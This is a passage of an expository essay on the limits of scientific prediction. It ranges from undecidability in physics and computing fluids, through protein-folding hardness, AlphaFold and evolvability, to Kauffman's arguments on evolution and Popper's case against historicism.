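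Cubitt and his colleagues later showed how abrupt such changes can be. In 2018 they described a lattice of six-state particles whose lowest-energy state is simple when the lattice is smaller than 15 by 15, but highly entangled above that size. As the number of states per particle increases, the size at which the change occurs can grow faster than any computable function, as the busy beaver numbers do. Someone who tested only samples below that size would be completely wrong about larger ones.

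The theorem does not rule out proving whether a particular material has a gap. In 1987 Ian Affleck, Tom Kennedy, Elliott Lieb and Hal Tasaki proved that a certain chain of magnetic particles has one, using the special form of its interactions. Kiefer (2024), in *Gödel's Undecidability Theorems and the Search for a Theory of Everything*, overlooks this when discussing why quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, are never found alone. He writes that the problem of proving this confinement from the theory of the strong nuclear force "seems to be undecidable", because it belongs to the general class of spectral-gap problems. But confinement is a single question about one theory, and though it may be very hard, belonging to an undecidable class does not make it unanswerable, just as Turing's theorem did not stop people from finding BB(5).

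### Fluids that compute

In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a fluid flow that can simulate any Turing machine. The fluid is ideal, with no viscosity, and the flow is steady, so the velocity at each place never changes. A speck of dust circling in the fluid repeatedly crosses an imaginary disc. Between crossings its position on the disc changes as Moore's point does in its square, so the circuits carry out the steps of a computation. No algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether the speck will ever enter a certain region of the fluid.

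As with Moore's particle, the speck's exact position encodes the tape's contents. The construction also needs an unusual space. The fluid fills a three-dimensional sphere, a closed space that curves back on itself, and the mathematicians adjusted the distances within it to suit the flow.

Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas then found steady flows with the same computational power in ordinary space, but these extend forever and have infinite energy. They also studied flows in a finite box, where fluid that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. For any fixed length of tape, some flow in the box simulates a machine with that much tape, and small disturbances do not disrupt the computation. The flow's energy increases with the length of the tape.

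The finite, slightly noisy fluid is therefore a computer with limited memory. Predicting the speck's path may take an impractical amount of calculation, but the problem is decidable. In 2025 Miranda and Peralta-Salas, with two other mathematicians, extended the infinite result to fluids with viscosity, again in specially designed spaces. None of these papers shows that the water in a river or a pipe computes anything, because the flows that compute are exceptional and have to be designed.

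### The case against a final theory

A theory of everything would be a single set of laws from which all the forces of nature follow. Kiefer recalls that the physicist Stephen Hawking suggested in a 1979 lecture at Cambridge that such a theory might arrive by the end of the twentieth century. Several physicists have since argued that Gödel's theorem rules out such a theory.

Stanley Jaki, a physicist and theologian, had argued since the 1960s that Gödel's theorems prevent physicists from ever being sure that a final theory is necessarily true, as the logician Feferman (2006) points out in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*. Jaki's argument rests mainly on the second theorem. A final theory would contain arithmetic, so it could not prove its own consistency. Jaki accepted that physicists might still find a theory that explained everything they knew. But physicists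 have never required a theory to prove its own consistency. They test it by experiment, which can only show that the theory has worked so far. A proof of consistency would not change this, because a consistent theory can still be wrong, as Newton's theory of gravity is about the orbit of Mercury.

The physicist Freeman Dyson used Gödel's first theorem to argue that physics is inexhaustible. Stöltzner, in *Gödel and the Theory of Everything*, quotes an early version in which Dyson only hoped that physics would turn out to be as inexhaustible as mathematics, and expected to be disappointed if a finite set of equations described all of physical reality. In a 2004 review of a book by the physicist Brian Greene, Dyson argued that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that include the rules for doing mathematics, so Gödel's theorem applies to them and physics is inexhaustible too.

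In *Gödel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) first treats a physical theory as a mathematical model, so that if some mathematical statements can't be proved, some physical outcomes can't be predicted. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, restated as whether an even number of wooden blocks can always be divided into two piles, neither of which can form a rectangle. But he sets this example aside because, for any given number of blocks, a finite number of trials settles the question.

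Hawking relies more on self-reference. People and their models are part of the universe that the models describe, so a physical theory refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does, and "one might therefore expect it to be either inconsistent or incomplete". He adds that a model stores information in an arrangement of particles, which have energy and therefore mass, so packing too much information into one region makes the region collapse into a black hole. He expects even a theory that accounts for this limit to be incomplete.

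This is an argument from analogy, and the shared feature does not have the same effect in both cases. Gödel's sentence produces incompleteness because arithmetic can express statements about proofs in the system itself. A physics book is also part of the universe it describes, but that does not make any of its equations a statement about its own unprovability. The black-hole limit restricts how much detail a record of the universe can contain, but laws need far less room than such a record. Maxwell's equations, for example, cover classical electricity and magnetism in a few lines.

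Hawking said he was glad to have changed his mind, because the search for understanding would never end and physicists, like mathematicians, would always have work.

### Complete laws with underivable consequences

Feferman replied to Dyson in The New York Review of Books in 2004. He agreed that if someone states the laws of physics in a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, the system leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. But the specifically physical laws in the system could still be complete. Torkel Franzén, another logician, made the same point in a book that Feferman quotes. Gödel's theorem does not exclude "a complete theory of stars, ghosts and cats, all rolled into one", provided that none of the theory's statements about them can be interpreted as statements about whole numbers.

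Feferman added that physicists use little of the mathematics that Gödel's theorem affects. They need calculus, algebra and geometry much more than the deeper theory of whole numbers. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory covers all the mathematics they use, and Feferman saw no evidence that physics would ever need anything stronger. He conjectured that all the mathematics used in science can be done in a far weaker system, one that proves no more about whole numbers than Peano arithmetic does.

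In a printed reply, Dyson thanked Feferman for showing that science is inexhaustible with or without Gödel's theorem. Feferman's letter had described a kind of inexhaustibility that doesn't depend on the theorem. Any useful set of axioms has infinitely many provable consequences, and at any time people have proved only finitely many of them. Most progress comes from using accepted principles ingeniously, and this work would continue even if nobody ever needed a new axiom.

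Franzén's proviso matters because the physical models that contain computers violate it. A statement about whether an infinite lattice has a gap can be equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. If set theory is sound, then for some of these lattices it can neither prove nor refute that there is a gap. The laws of these lattices are still completely known, because Cubitt and his colleagues wrote them down. Likewise, the Game of Life has no undiscovered rules, although any given proof system leaves some questions about its patterns unsettled.

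The cosmologist Barrow makes the same distinction in *Gödel and Physics*. He sees no reason for incompleteness to hinder the search for the laws of nature, but expects it to limit what people can predict about the outcomes of those laws. Gödel had a similar example, which Stöltzner quotes from Gödel's unpublished papers. The laws for a single electronic tube, the forerunner of the transistor, are simple, but they do not by themselves include the general laws for circuits of any number of tubes, which have to be worked out mathematically. If the mathematical problem turned out to be unsolvable, Gödel thought, people might have to establish the general law by observation.

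Undecidability could affect basic predictions in one approach to quantum gravity, the still unfinished theory that would unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's general relativity. Kiefer describes a 1986 argument by Robert Geroch and James Hartle about this approach, in which physicists calculate a prediction by adding up contributions from all possible shapes of four-dimensional space-time. To avoid counting a shape twice, physicists would have to tell whether two descriptions give the same shape, and no algorithm can do this in every case. This could make the theory hard to test. But the difficulty is with present formulations, and another formulation might avoid the sum.

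### Whether space-time is discrete

Kiefer concludes that physicists can never decide whether a theory is final unless space-time is fundamentally discrete and the world contains only finitely many independent quantities. Most candidates for a final theory, including string theory, treat space and time as a continuum, which has as many points as there are real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis, and mathematicians have constructed alternative continua with many more points. Kiefer infers that nobody will know the fine structure of space-time as long as physics uses a continuum at the most basic level. He adds that only observation can eventually show whether space is continuous or discrete.

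A theory of a continuum can be complete, as Tarski's theory of the real numbers is. Many questions about the Game of Life are undecidable on an infinite grid, even though its cells and time steps are discrete. Only the finite total in Kiefer's condition removes undecidability. He cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the observable universe can register about 10<sup>120</sup> bits.

The continuum hypothesis would matter to physicists only if some observation depended on it. Logicians have shown that adding either the hypothesis or its negation to the standard axioms gives no new theorems about whole numbers. So if a theory predicts a number that a computer can calculate digit by digit, each digit is the same whichever axiom a physicist adopts.

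Finiteness would make every calculation possible in principle, but it would not show that a theory is final. For reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorems, a theory that agrees with every experiment may still approximate a deeper one that differs only at scales nobody has tested. That was true of Newton's theory for two centuries.

A theorem can reveal that a physical theory is not final, as happened with general relativity. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that under broad conditions, such as those inside a collapsing star, the paths of some light rays in the theory end. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, takes this as a sign that the model fails there and that physicists need another theory to describe what happens. Romero compares the result to Gödel's but notes that a new theory can drop Penrose's assumptions and avoid the breakdown, whereas every suitable formal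 system has its own unprovable sentences. Romero also thinks that Gödel's theorem does not undermine Hilbert's plan to give individual physical theories precise axioms, and sets out general relativity in ten axioms.

### The 2025 papers on quantum gravity

Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and several other physicists revived the dispute in 2025 with two papers. In one, *Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete*, they treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a consistent formal system that has finitely many axioms and contains arithmetic, so Gödel's theorems apply. They also use Tarski's theorem that no such system can define truth for all the statements in its own language, and Chaitin's theorem about complexity. They conclude that a theory of everything needs some "non-algorithmic" ingredient.

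The second paper, *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), describes this ingredient as a "truth predicate" added to the formal system. Its axioms, which no machine can list, mark statements as true. The extended theory certifies every Gödel sentence of the original system. The physicists also argue that the universe cannot be a computer simulation, because a simulation would be an algorithm and would miss the non-algorithmic truths.

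Gödel's theorem does apply to a formal system with these properties, but the problem is that "complete" has two meanings here. One requirement in the first paper is that the theory describe phenomena at all scales, from the smallest lengths to the whole cosmos, while Gödel's theorem is about logical completeness. A theory could predict the result of every experiment correctly and still leave a Gödel sentence undecided.

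The physicists suggest that unprovable sentences correspond to physical facts, such as the exact internal state of a black hole, but they do not show how to translate one into the other. Nor should the laws of physics be expected to imply the internal state of a particular black hole, just as Newton's laws do not imply that the Sun has eight planets.

They misstate Chaitin's theorem when they claim that a formal system cannot prove any statement whose complexity exceeds a certain limit. The theorem restricts only statements about complexity itself. For example, arithmetic can prove n + 0 = n even when n has a million random digits. Their argument that complicated black-hole states must be beyond the theory's reach therefore fails.

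Like the system that takes all truths of arithmetic as axioms, the extended theory gives no method for finding anything out. Faizal and Krauss's group claims that undecidable phenomena already provide evidence for the theory, because an experiment might realise a property that no algorithm can decide. But an experiment on one object answers one question, and only infinite families of questions can be undecidable.

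*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short comment written as a personal project, objects to the claim about simulation. A computer can run the Game of Life without answering undecidable questions about it, because each tick requires only the rules and the present pattern. Incompleteness limits what an observer can prove about the pattern's future, but it does not stop the computer from producing the next tick. To rule out a simulation, one would have to show that nature solves an undecidable problem in moving from one state to the next, and Redden finds no evidence that it does. Gödel's theorem alone therefore cannot settle whether the universe is computable, though Redden's argument does not prove that it is.

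The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made a related objection, quoted in Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025): "We have never measured any quantity that is provably uncomputable." The known examples, she says, all involve a limit such as infinitely many atoms or an infinitely fine lattice. She thinks the paper assumes what it sets out to prove. One could equally reverse its argument and treat the absence of uncomputable measurements as evidence that the universe is an algorithm.

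### Laws, consequences and devices

Greene, whose book Dyson had reviewed, protested in the same issue of The New York Review of Books that he had never expected physics to end with a final theory. He wrote that the search for the basic constituents of the universe and their laws might one day finish, but that this would complete only one limited part of science. Chemists and biologists would still have to work out what the laws imply for complicated things.

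They usually cannot do so by derivation, for reasons that have little to do with Gödel. Physicists have had the theory of the strong nuclear force since the 1970s, and they believe the behaviour of atomic nuclei follows from it. But the calculations are so complicated that, as Kiefer notes, nuclear physicists still rely on simplified models in their everyday work. An undecidability theorem would add little here, because a nucleus contains at most a few hundred particles and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

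Technology depends even less on a final theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics. Engineers later used those laws to work out how efficient such engines could become. Hawking thought the present theory of particles would be adequate for all practical purposes for at least a hundred years, although it leaves out gravity.

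Conversely, an engineer who knew all the laws of physics would still not know which arrangement of atoms makes the best battery. The spectral gap theorem rules out one program engineers might want, which would correctly determine from any description of interactions whether an infinitely large sample would have a gap. Engineers can still calculate the answer for particular families of materials, or make a sample and test it. Physicists have measured the energy gap for electrons in silicon, for example, at about 1.1 electronvolts at room temperature.

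## Biology: protein folding, evolution and life without fixed laws

Since the 1920s physicists have known the laws that govern the atoms in a protein, but for decades nobody could reliably work out a protein's shape from them. A cell makes a protein by joining amino acids, of twenty standard kinds, into a chain. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and found that it refolded by itself and worked again. He concluded that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy, so predicting the shape looked like a search for that minimum.

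### Folding on a grid

The simplest version of this search is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model, which Ken Dill introduced in the 1980s. It reduces the twenty amino acids to two kinds of bead, H for those that avoid water and P for those that mix with it. The chain runs from point to point on a square or cubic grid and may not visit a point twice. As *An ant colony optimisation algorithm for the 2D and 3D hydrophobic polar* explains, the energy falls by 1 for every two H beads that sit side by side on the grid without being neighbours in the chain. The chain HPPH has energy 0 when it is straight. When it bends into a square, its H ends sit side by side and its energy is −1, the lowest possible. A chain of 100 beads has more than 10<sup>42</sup> possible shapes on a square grid.

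In 1998 Pierluigi Crescenzi and four colleagues proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard on a square grid, and Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for a cubic grid. Berger and Leighton started from a packing problem, which asks whether items of various sizes can fill a set of bins exactly. They translated the items and bins into a chain whose H beads can form a perfect cube only if the items fit.

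Researchers took this as a reason for pessimism. *A replica exchange Monte Carlo algorithm for protein folding* infers that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist. *A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* cites an estimate that, in the worst case, a chain of n amino acids takes very roughly e to the power of n<sup>2/3</sup> nanoseconds to fold. That is about two seconds for 100 amino acids and 10<sup>27</sup> years for 1,000. Long proteins fold faster than this because they consist of sections, called domains, that fold more or less separately.

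Fast approximations exist. *Protein folding in HP model on hexagonal lattices with diagonals* describes one for the square grid that guarantees at least a third of the greatest possible number of contacts. Such approximations are not much use to biologists, because a fold with a third of the contacts may look nothing like the best one.

### AlphaFold and its successors

John Moult and Ron Unger published an earlier NP-hardness proof for protein folding in 1993. The next year, Moult co-founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a competition in which research groups predict protein structures that experimenters are about to publish. One of its main scores, from 0 to 100, measures how much of a predicted backbone lies close to its position in the experimental structure.

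AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in the CASP structure-prediction contest in 2020, starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together across species are therefore probably close together in space. A neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures uses these patterns to refine a table of relations between all pairs of positions, and a second network converts the table into coordinates. The program then runs its result back through the networks a few times to correct it.

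The median of the best scores in that year's competition exceeded 90. According to The Decoder, AlphaFold 2 predicted 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as experiments could determine them. Its developers John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now contains more than 260 million predicted structures. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an even larger collection from another program, ESMFold2.

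Scores for single proteins have since levelled off. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports a small improvement between 2020 and 2022 and almost none in 2024, although AlphaFold 3 had come out by then. It attributes this to errors in the measured structures, since a prediction cannot usefully agree with a structure more closely than those errors allow. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) likewise reports barely any room for improvement in the backbone. The plateau is real, but it comes from the way CASP measures success and has nothing to do with NP-hardness.

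Other tasks still have plenty of room for improvement. In 2024 the best predictions of how an antibody attaches to its target were poor in three of eight cases. For RNA, a molecule related to DNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both did badly unless a similar structure was already available. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) says the 2024 results suggest a performance plateau, and the 2026 round focuses on these weak areas.

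The likely cause is a shortage of data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that far fewer RNA structures are available for training. Antibodies and their targets have no long history of evolving together, so they lack the correlated mutations that AlphaFold relies on. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the blogger couteiral blames the general slowdown on reliance on such mutations. Couteiral doubts that computing power is the obstacle, since training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices.

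Xinhua (2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in the 2026 round for single proteins and for immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies. Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best candidate. The rankings compare methods with each other, so a first place doesn't show how close the predictions came to the experimental structures.

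### Why the proof and the program are compatible

AlphaFold does not solve the problem that Berger and Leighton proved hard. Their proof relies on chains that encode difficult packing problems, and cells do not need such chains. A protein that gets stuck halfway through folding does not work and may form harmful clumps, so natural selection tends to remove it. Most proteins that biologists study therefore fold easily. Engineers who design new proteins can also choose sequences that fold well.

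AlphaFold also has more information than a solver of the mathematical HP problem, who gets only the sequence. It draws on the results of thousands of experiments and on evolutionary evidence of which mutations a protein tolerates.

A useful prediction also does not have to be the exact lowest-energy shape. Some proteins do not even settle into that shape. Serpins, which block enzymes that cut other proteins, work by staying in a strained shape and snapping into a more stable one when an enzyme attacks them. A program that always found the lowest-energy shape would therefore get a working serpin wrong.

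If P ≠ NP, no fast program, including any future version of AlphaFold, can find the best fold of every HP chain. This limit hardly affects biologists, but a protein's size still matters in practice. In the 2024 round of CASP, 21 of the structures or parts of structures scored had a best score below 90, and only three of these came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

### Which behaviours can evolve

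Natural selection can be treated as an algorithm that searches among mutants. In 2009, Leslie Valiant published a theory of what such a search can achieve in a reasonable time.

In Valiant's model, an organism follows a rule that links conditions to responses. For example, a cell might make a certain protein depending on which of n chemicals are present. An ideal rule gives the best response in every condition, and an organism's performance is how often its rule agrees with the ideal one. In each generation, selection tests a limited number of mutant rules on a limited number of experiences. It keeps one that performs better than the current rule or, if there is none, one that performs about as well. A class of rules is evolvable if, for any ideal rule in the class, this process gets close to that rule in a number of generations that grows only polynomially with n.

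Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond if all the chemicals in a certain set are present" are evolvable if all combinations of chemicals are equally likely. Rules of the form "respond if an odd number of the chemicals in a certain set are present" are not. The reason is already visible with two chemicals, A and B. The table shows how often each rule agrees with the ideal one:

| Current rule | Ideal: respond if both are present | Ideal: respond if exactly one is present |
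|---|---|---|
| Always respond | 25% | 50% |
| Respond if A is present | 75% | 50% |
| The ideal rule itself | 100% | 100% |

In the first case, a half-right rule does better than a wholly wrong one, so selection can favour it. In the second, a rule based on the wrong set is right exactly half the time, however close that set is to the right one. Twenty chemicals can form about a million sets, and 100 can form about 10<sup>30</sup>, so a population could find the right set only by luck. Unlike limits based on NP-hardness, this one does not depend on an unproved assumption about computation.

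This result depends on the model's assumptions that the ideal rule stays fixed and that selection responds only to overall performance. Known cells seem to use rules that are easy to evolve. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, makes large amounts of its lactose-digesting enzymes only if lactose is present and glucose is absent. No known organism depends on detecting whether the number of chemicals present, out of dozens, is odd or even. We would expect this from Valiant's theorem, but perhaps no organism has ever needed such a rule.

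### Fitness landscapes that are hard to climb

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb through a landscape where each genotype's height is its fitness. A genotype's neighbours are those one mutation away, and a local peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. The traditional view is that a population soon reaches a local peak, though perhaps not the highest one. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* also states that populations are expected to end at local peaks, but notes that little is known about the structure of complicated landscapes.

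In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev proved that on some landscapes a population cannot reach any local peak in a reasonable time. To see how a climb can become long, suppose a gene has three sites, each 0 or 1, and fitness rises in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation, so a population can climb through all eight, even though the peak at 100 is one mutation from the start. With n sites, the same pattern allows a climb of 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 steps.

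A population that takes beneficial mutations at random will usually find a shortcut on that landscape. Kaznatcheev described other single-peaked landscapes that also have a short route to the peak, but on which common models of selection still take exponentially many steps. On some landscapes with several peaks, every uphill route from certain starting points is exponentially long. If an unproved assumption similar to P ≠ NP holds, no evolutionary process, even one that sometimes goes downhill, can find a local peak quickly on every landscape of this kind.

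A population that has not reached a fitness peak always has a beneficial mutation available, so its fitness can keep rising for a very long time on a hard landscape, while populations on easy landscapes level off sooner. The forecast that a proven limit makes progress level off is therefore wrong in this case.

The evidence that real landscapes are hard is indirect. The biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in February 1988, and by 2019 they had passed 70,000 generations. In 2013 his group reported that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, along a curve with no upper limit. Kaznatcheev showed that on a hard landscape, the benefits of new mutations must shrink slowly, as they do along this curve. But Lenski's group had already explained the curve by diminishing returns and competition between beneficial mutations, without assuming a hard landscape.

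Direct measurements cover only a tiny part of any genome. In 2023 Andrei Papkou and colleagues published the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of one *E. coli* gene in the presence of an antibiotic. They found 514 peaks, but evolving populations could reach the highest ones by many uphill routes. This suggests that a rugged landscape need not be hard to climb. It does not show how common hard landscapes are, because exponential growth becomes a serious obstacle only when many more sites can vary.

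Finding one particular new function can also take exponential time. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* proves this for several model landscapes. The search can take this long even if it starts only a few mutations from its target, because most mutations lead away from it. The paper also shows that evolution can succeed in polynomial time if some process keeps supplying fresh copies of the starting sequence, as gene duplication might, because this gives evolution many new attempts.

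### Predicting where evolution will go

Day (2011) applies computability theory directly to a model of evolution in *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability*. The theorem concerns whether a theory could be used to determine, for any possible state of a population, whether evolution will ever produce it, for example whether a pandemic of the 1918 influenza strain will happen again.

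The organisms in the model carry DNA that can grow to any length, and a known rule determines each generation from the one before. Each possible state of the population is assigned a whole number, so evolution becomes a program that prints a sequence of numbers. If there were finitely many states, an algorithm could tell which numbers would appear, just as the halting problem is decidable for computers with finite memory. But because DNA can grow without limit, there are infinitely many states, and there may be no such algorithm.

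Day proves that a theory which answers all these questions exists if and only if evolution is "progressive", meaning that one can number the states so that the number rises with every generation. To find out whether state 500 will ever occur, one then runs the model until the numbers pass 500. If state 500 has not appeared by then, it never will.

The theorem is an idealisation because real genomes have a limited length, but the number of possible genomes is still enormous. The smallest of the influenza virus's eight genome segments has about 800 genetic letters, which allows 4<sup>800</sup> versions. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* notes that any real biosphere is finite, yet life has kept producing new forms for about four billion years without any clear sign of saturation. Day's theorem gives no reason to expect saturation,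 since it limits only what a general method can predict.

### The argument that no law entails evolution

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, make a much broader claim, that no physical law determines the course of evolution. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To apply a law of motion, physicists first specify the space of all possible states. For balls on a billiard table, this consists of every position and speed the balls can have.
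2. In biology, the relevant variables include the functions of an organism's parts, such as how much blood a heart pumps.
3. Evolution keeps finding new functions for old parts. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal flew with them, and the swim bladder that keeps a fish afloat may have evolved from a lung.
4. Nobody can list all such functions in advance, so nobody can specify the space of possibilities or write equations of motion for it.
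5. Therefore no law entails the evolution of life.

In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) accept that physics can explain how an existing heart works. Their claim is about how hearts came to exist at all, since most complicated things never will. They support it with a calculation about proteins 200 amino acids long. There are about 10<sup>260</sup> possible proteins of that length, and they estimate that making each one once would take 10<sup>37</sup> times the age of the universe, even if every particle in the universe made a new one in every shortest possible unit of time. Their own figures give about 10<sup>120</sup> times, which strengthens their point.

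Kauffman and Roli illustrate the fourth step with a screwdriver. It can turn screws, open paint tins, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can deduce all its uses from knowing some of them, and in 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection. They conclude that the uses of a thing do not form a mathematical set, because nobody can prove that two things have the same uses. Without sets, they argue, there are no numbers or equations for the new functions that arise through evolution.

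This last inference is mistaken. In set theory, two sets are equal if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can find that out. No machine can list the programs that run forever, but those programs still form a set, and logicians prove theorems about it.

Kauffman and Roli consider the objection that evolution could be described at the level of particles, where the space of possibilities is fixed. They reply that explanations in biology run from the whole organism down to its parts, since hearts exist only because animals with hearts survived. Even if they are right, the laws of physics and chance could still together determine which animals arise. Our inability to list the functions of future organs does not show that no law governs the atoms in them.

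They also reject approximate theories of evolution, arguing that nobody can assign probabilities or estimate errors without a list of possibilities. Lenski's experiment suggests that this goes too far. When his group fitted a curve to only the early fitness data, it predicted later average fitness well. But the curve gave no indication that after about 31,000 generations one population would begin to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in its flasks all along and that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

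The argument is neither a theorem nor a reduction. Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, call it "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration" and say that it is not parallel to Gödel's theorem, because it does not take place within a formal system. Later, however, they write that the evolving biosphere "instantiates" the theorem and goes beyond it. This claim rests on a resemblance between a new function that nobody can deduce from old ones and a statement that a system cannot prove. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* nevertheless cites their work as a mathematical proof and presents its own conclusions as "logically and necessarily true".

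In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, the philosopher Van der Merwe grants Kauffman's premises but argues that his theory still rests on claims it does not defend. For example, it treats possibilities as real things that life creates and then moves into, and it holds that an organism's needs can cause its parts to exist. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* instead defines open-ended evolution mathematically, so that researchers can look for it in simple computer models.

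Kauffman and his colleagues expect life to go on producing new things without end, so even if they are right, biology does not level off. The limit they propose is on scientists' ability to deduce those things in advance.

### Buechner's defence of biology

The philosopher Jeff Buechner argued in 2010 that Gödel's theorems may not limit neuroscience. He extended the argument to molecular biology, systems biology (the study of how a cell's many parts work together) and synthetic biology (the building of new biological parts). Buechner treats the theorems as independence results. They would obstruct a biologist only if a question that matters in biology were independent of the axioms in use and no acceptable change of axioms or methods would get round the problem. He argues that no finite mind could carry out the computation needed to show that biologists can never avoid the obstacle.

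This conclusion is modest, since the lack of a proof that a limit exists does not show that there is none. An example from chemistry supports him. Suppose we have a list of reactions, such as A + B → C, and a starting collection of molecules, and want to know whether some series of reactions could produce another given collection. In 1981 Ernst Mayr published an algorithm that always answers this question, even though it looks like a halting problem because the number of molecules can grow without limit. The algorithm can take an astronomically long time, so here too the difficulty is the amount of computation required.

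Artificial life researchers have a similar dispute. Sullins (1997), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Artificial Life*, finds that the theorems cannot rule out living robots. He thinks they might cast some doubt on whether life could exist entirely inside a computer, but only for people who share Gödel's belief that mathematical objects are real.

### Ceilings that physics sets for cells

Biology does have plateaus in the strict sense, and physicists can calculate where they are. An enzyme cannot process molecules faster than they reach it. In still water, molecules move about at random, or diffuse, and the number that hit a ball of radius R each second is 4πDRc. Here c is their concentration and D measures how fast they diffuse, about 10<sup>−9</sup> square metres per second for a small molecule. The table gives rates at a concentration of one millionth of a mole per litre:

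| | Molecules per second |
|---|---|
| Collisions with a ball of radius 1 nanometre | about 7,600 |
| Usual ceiling for an enzyme, whose active site is only part of its surface | about 100 to 1,000 |
| Triosephosphate isomerase, which helps to break down sugar | about 240 |
| Median enzyme | about 0.1 |

Triosephosphate isomerase works almost as fast as diffusion allows, so a better catalyst would hardly speed up the reaction. Most enzymes are thousands of times slower than that limit, according to a 2011 survey of several thousand enzymes by Arren Bar-Even and colleagues. Presumably the cell gains little from making them faster.

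The ceiling also depends on how molecules reach the enzyme. Superoxide dismutase removes a harmful, negatively charged form of oxygen. Its electric field attracts these molecules, so it works faster than random collisions alone would permit. In 1992 Elizabeth Getzoff and colleagues made the enzyme even faster by altering it to strengthen the attraction.

In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell used the same physics to calculate how accurately a cell can sense a chemical. A bacterium with a radius of one micrometre, in a solution of one billionth of a mole per litre, also encounters at most about 7,600 molecules per second. Random arrivals make a count of N molecules uncertain by about √N, so even a cell that registered every arrival would misjudge the concentration by just over 1 per cent after one second. It would have to count for four times as long to halve the error, but a swimming bacterium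 has only a few seconds before random jostling turns it in a new direction.

The more receptors a cell has, the less each extra one helps. Berg and Purcell calculated that a cell with about 3,100 receptors, each with a radius of one nanometre, catches half as many molecules as a cell that absorbs everything it touches, so adding more can at most double the number caught. Those 3,100 receptors cover less than a thousandth of the cell's surface.

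Berg and Purcell thought that bacteria come close to this limit. In 2024 Henry Mattingly and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how much information *E. coli* obtains about changing concentrations as it swims. The bacteria obtained about a hundred times less than an ideal sensor would get from the same molecules, so something inside the cell keeps its sensing well below the physical limit.

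## Predicting knowledge and events that do not yet exist

Kauffman and Roli argue that nobody can list in advance the functions that evolution will produce. The philosopher Karl Popper had already made a similar claim about human discoveries. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he attacked historicism, his term for the belief that scientific laws let people predict the course of history. One of his targets was Marxism, which held that capitalism must collapse and give way to socialism.

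The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface, which sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
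5. So the historicists' basic aim is misconceived.

Popper defended the second step by saying that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If an engineer in 1900 had predicted exactly how a transistor works, that prediction would have been the discovery, and we would date the transistor to 1900 instead of 1947.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people do not know yet, then nobody knows it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. Similarly, a professor can truthfully tell a class that they will not know the answers to the exam questions they cannot answer, even if the exam turns out to contain no such questions. The article does expect future discoveries to surprise us, but it bases this on past discoveries, not on logic. Lagerspetz (2004),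 in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. Its first step, for instance, is a generalisation about what drives history.

Popper's argument also fits some discoveries better than others. It holds in full for proofs, explanations and designs, where stating the content is most of the discovery. Many mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true long before the proof of November 2026, but nobody could have described that proof in advance without having found it.

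### Timing, direction and level

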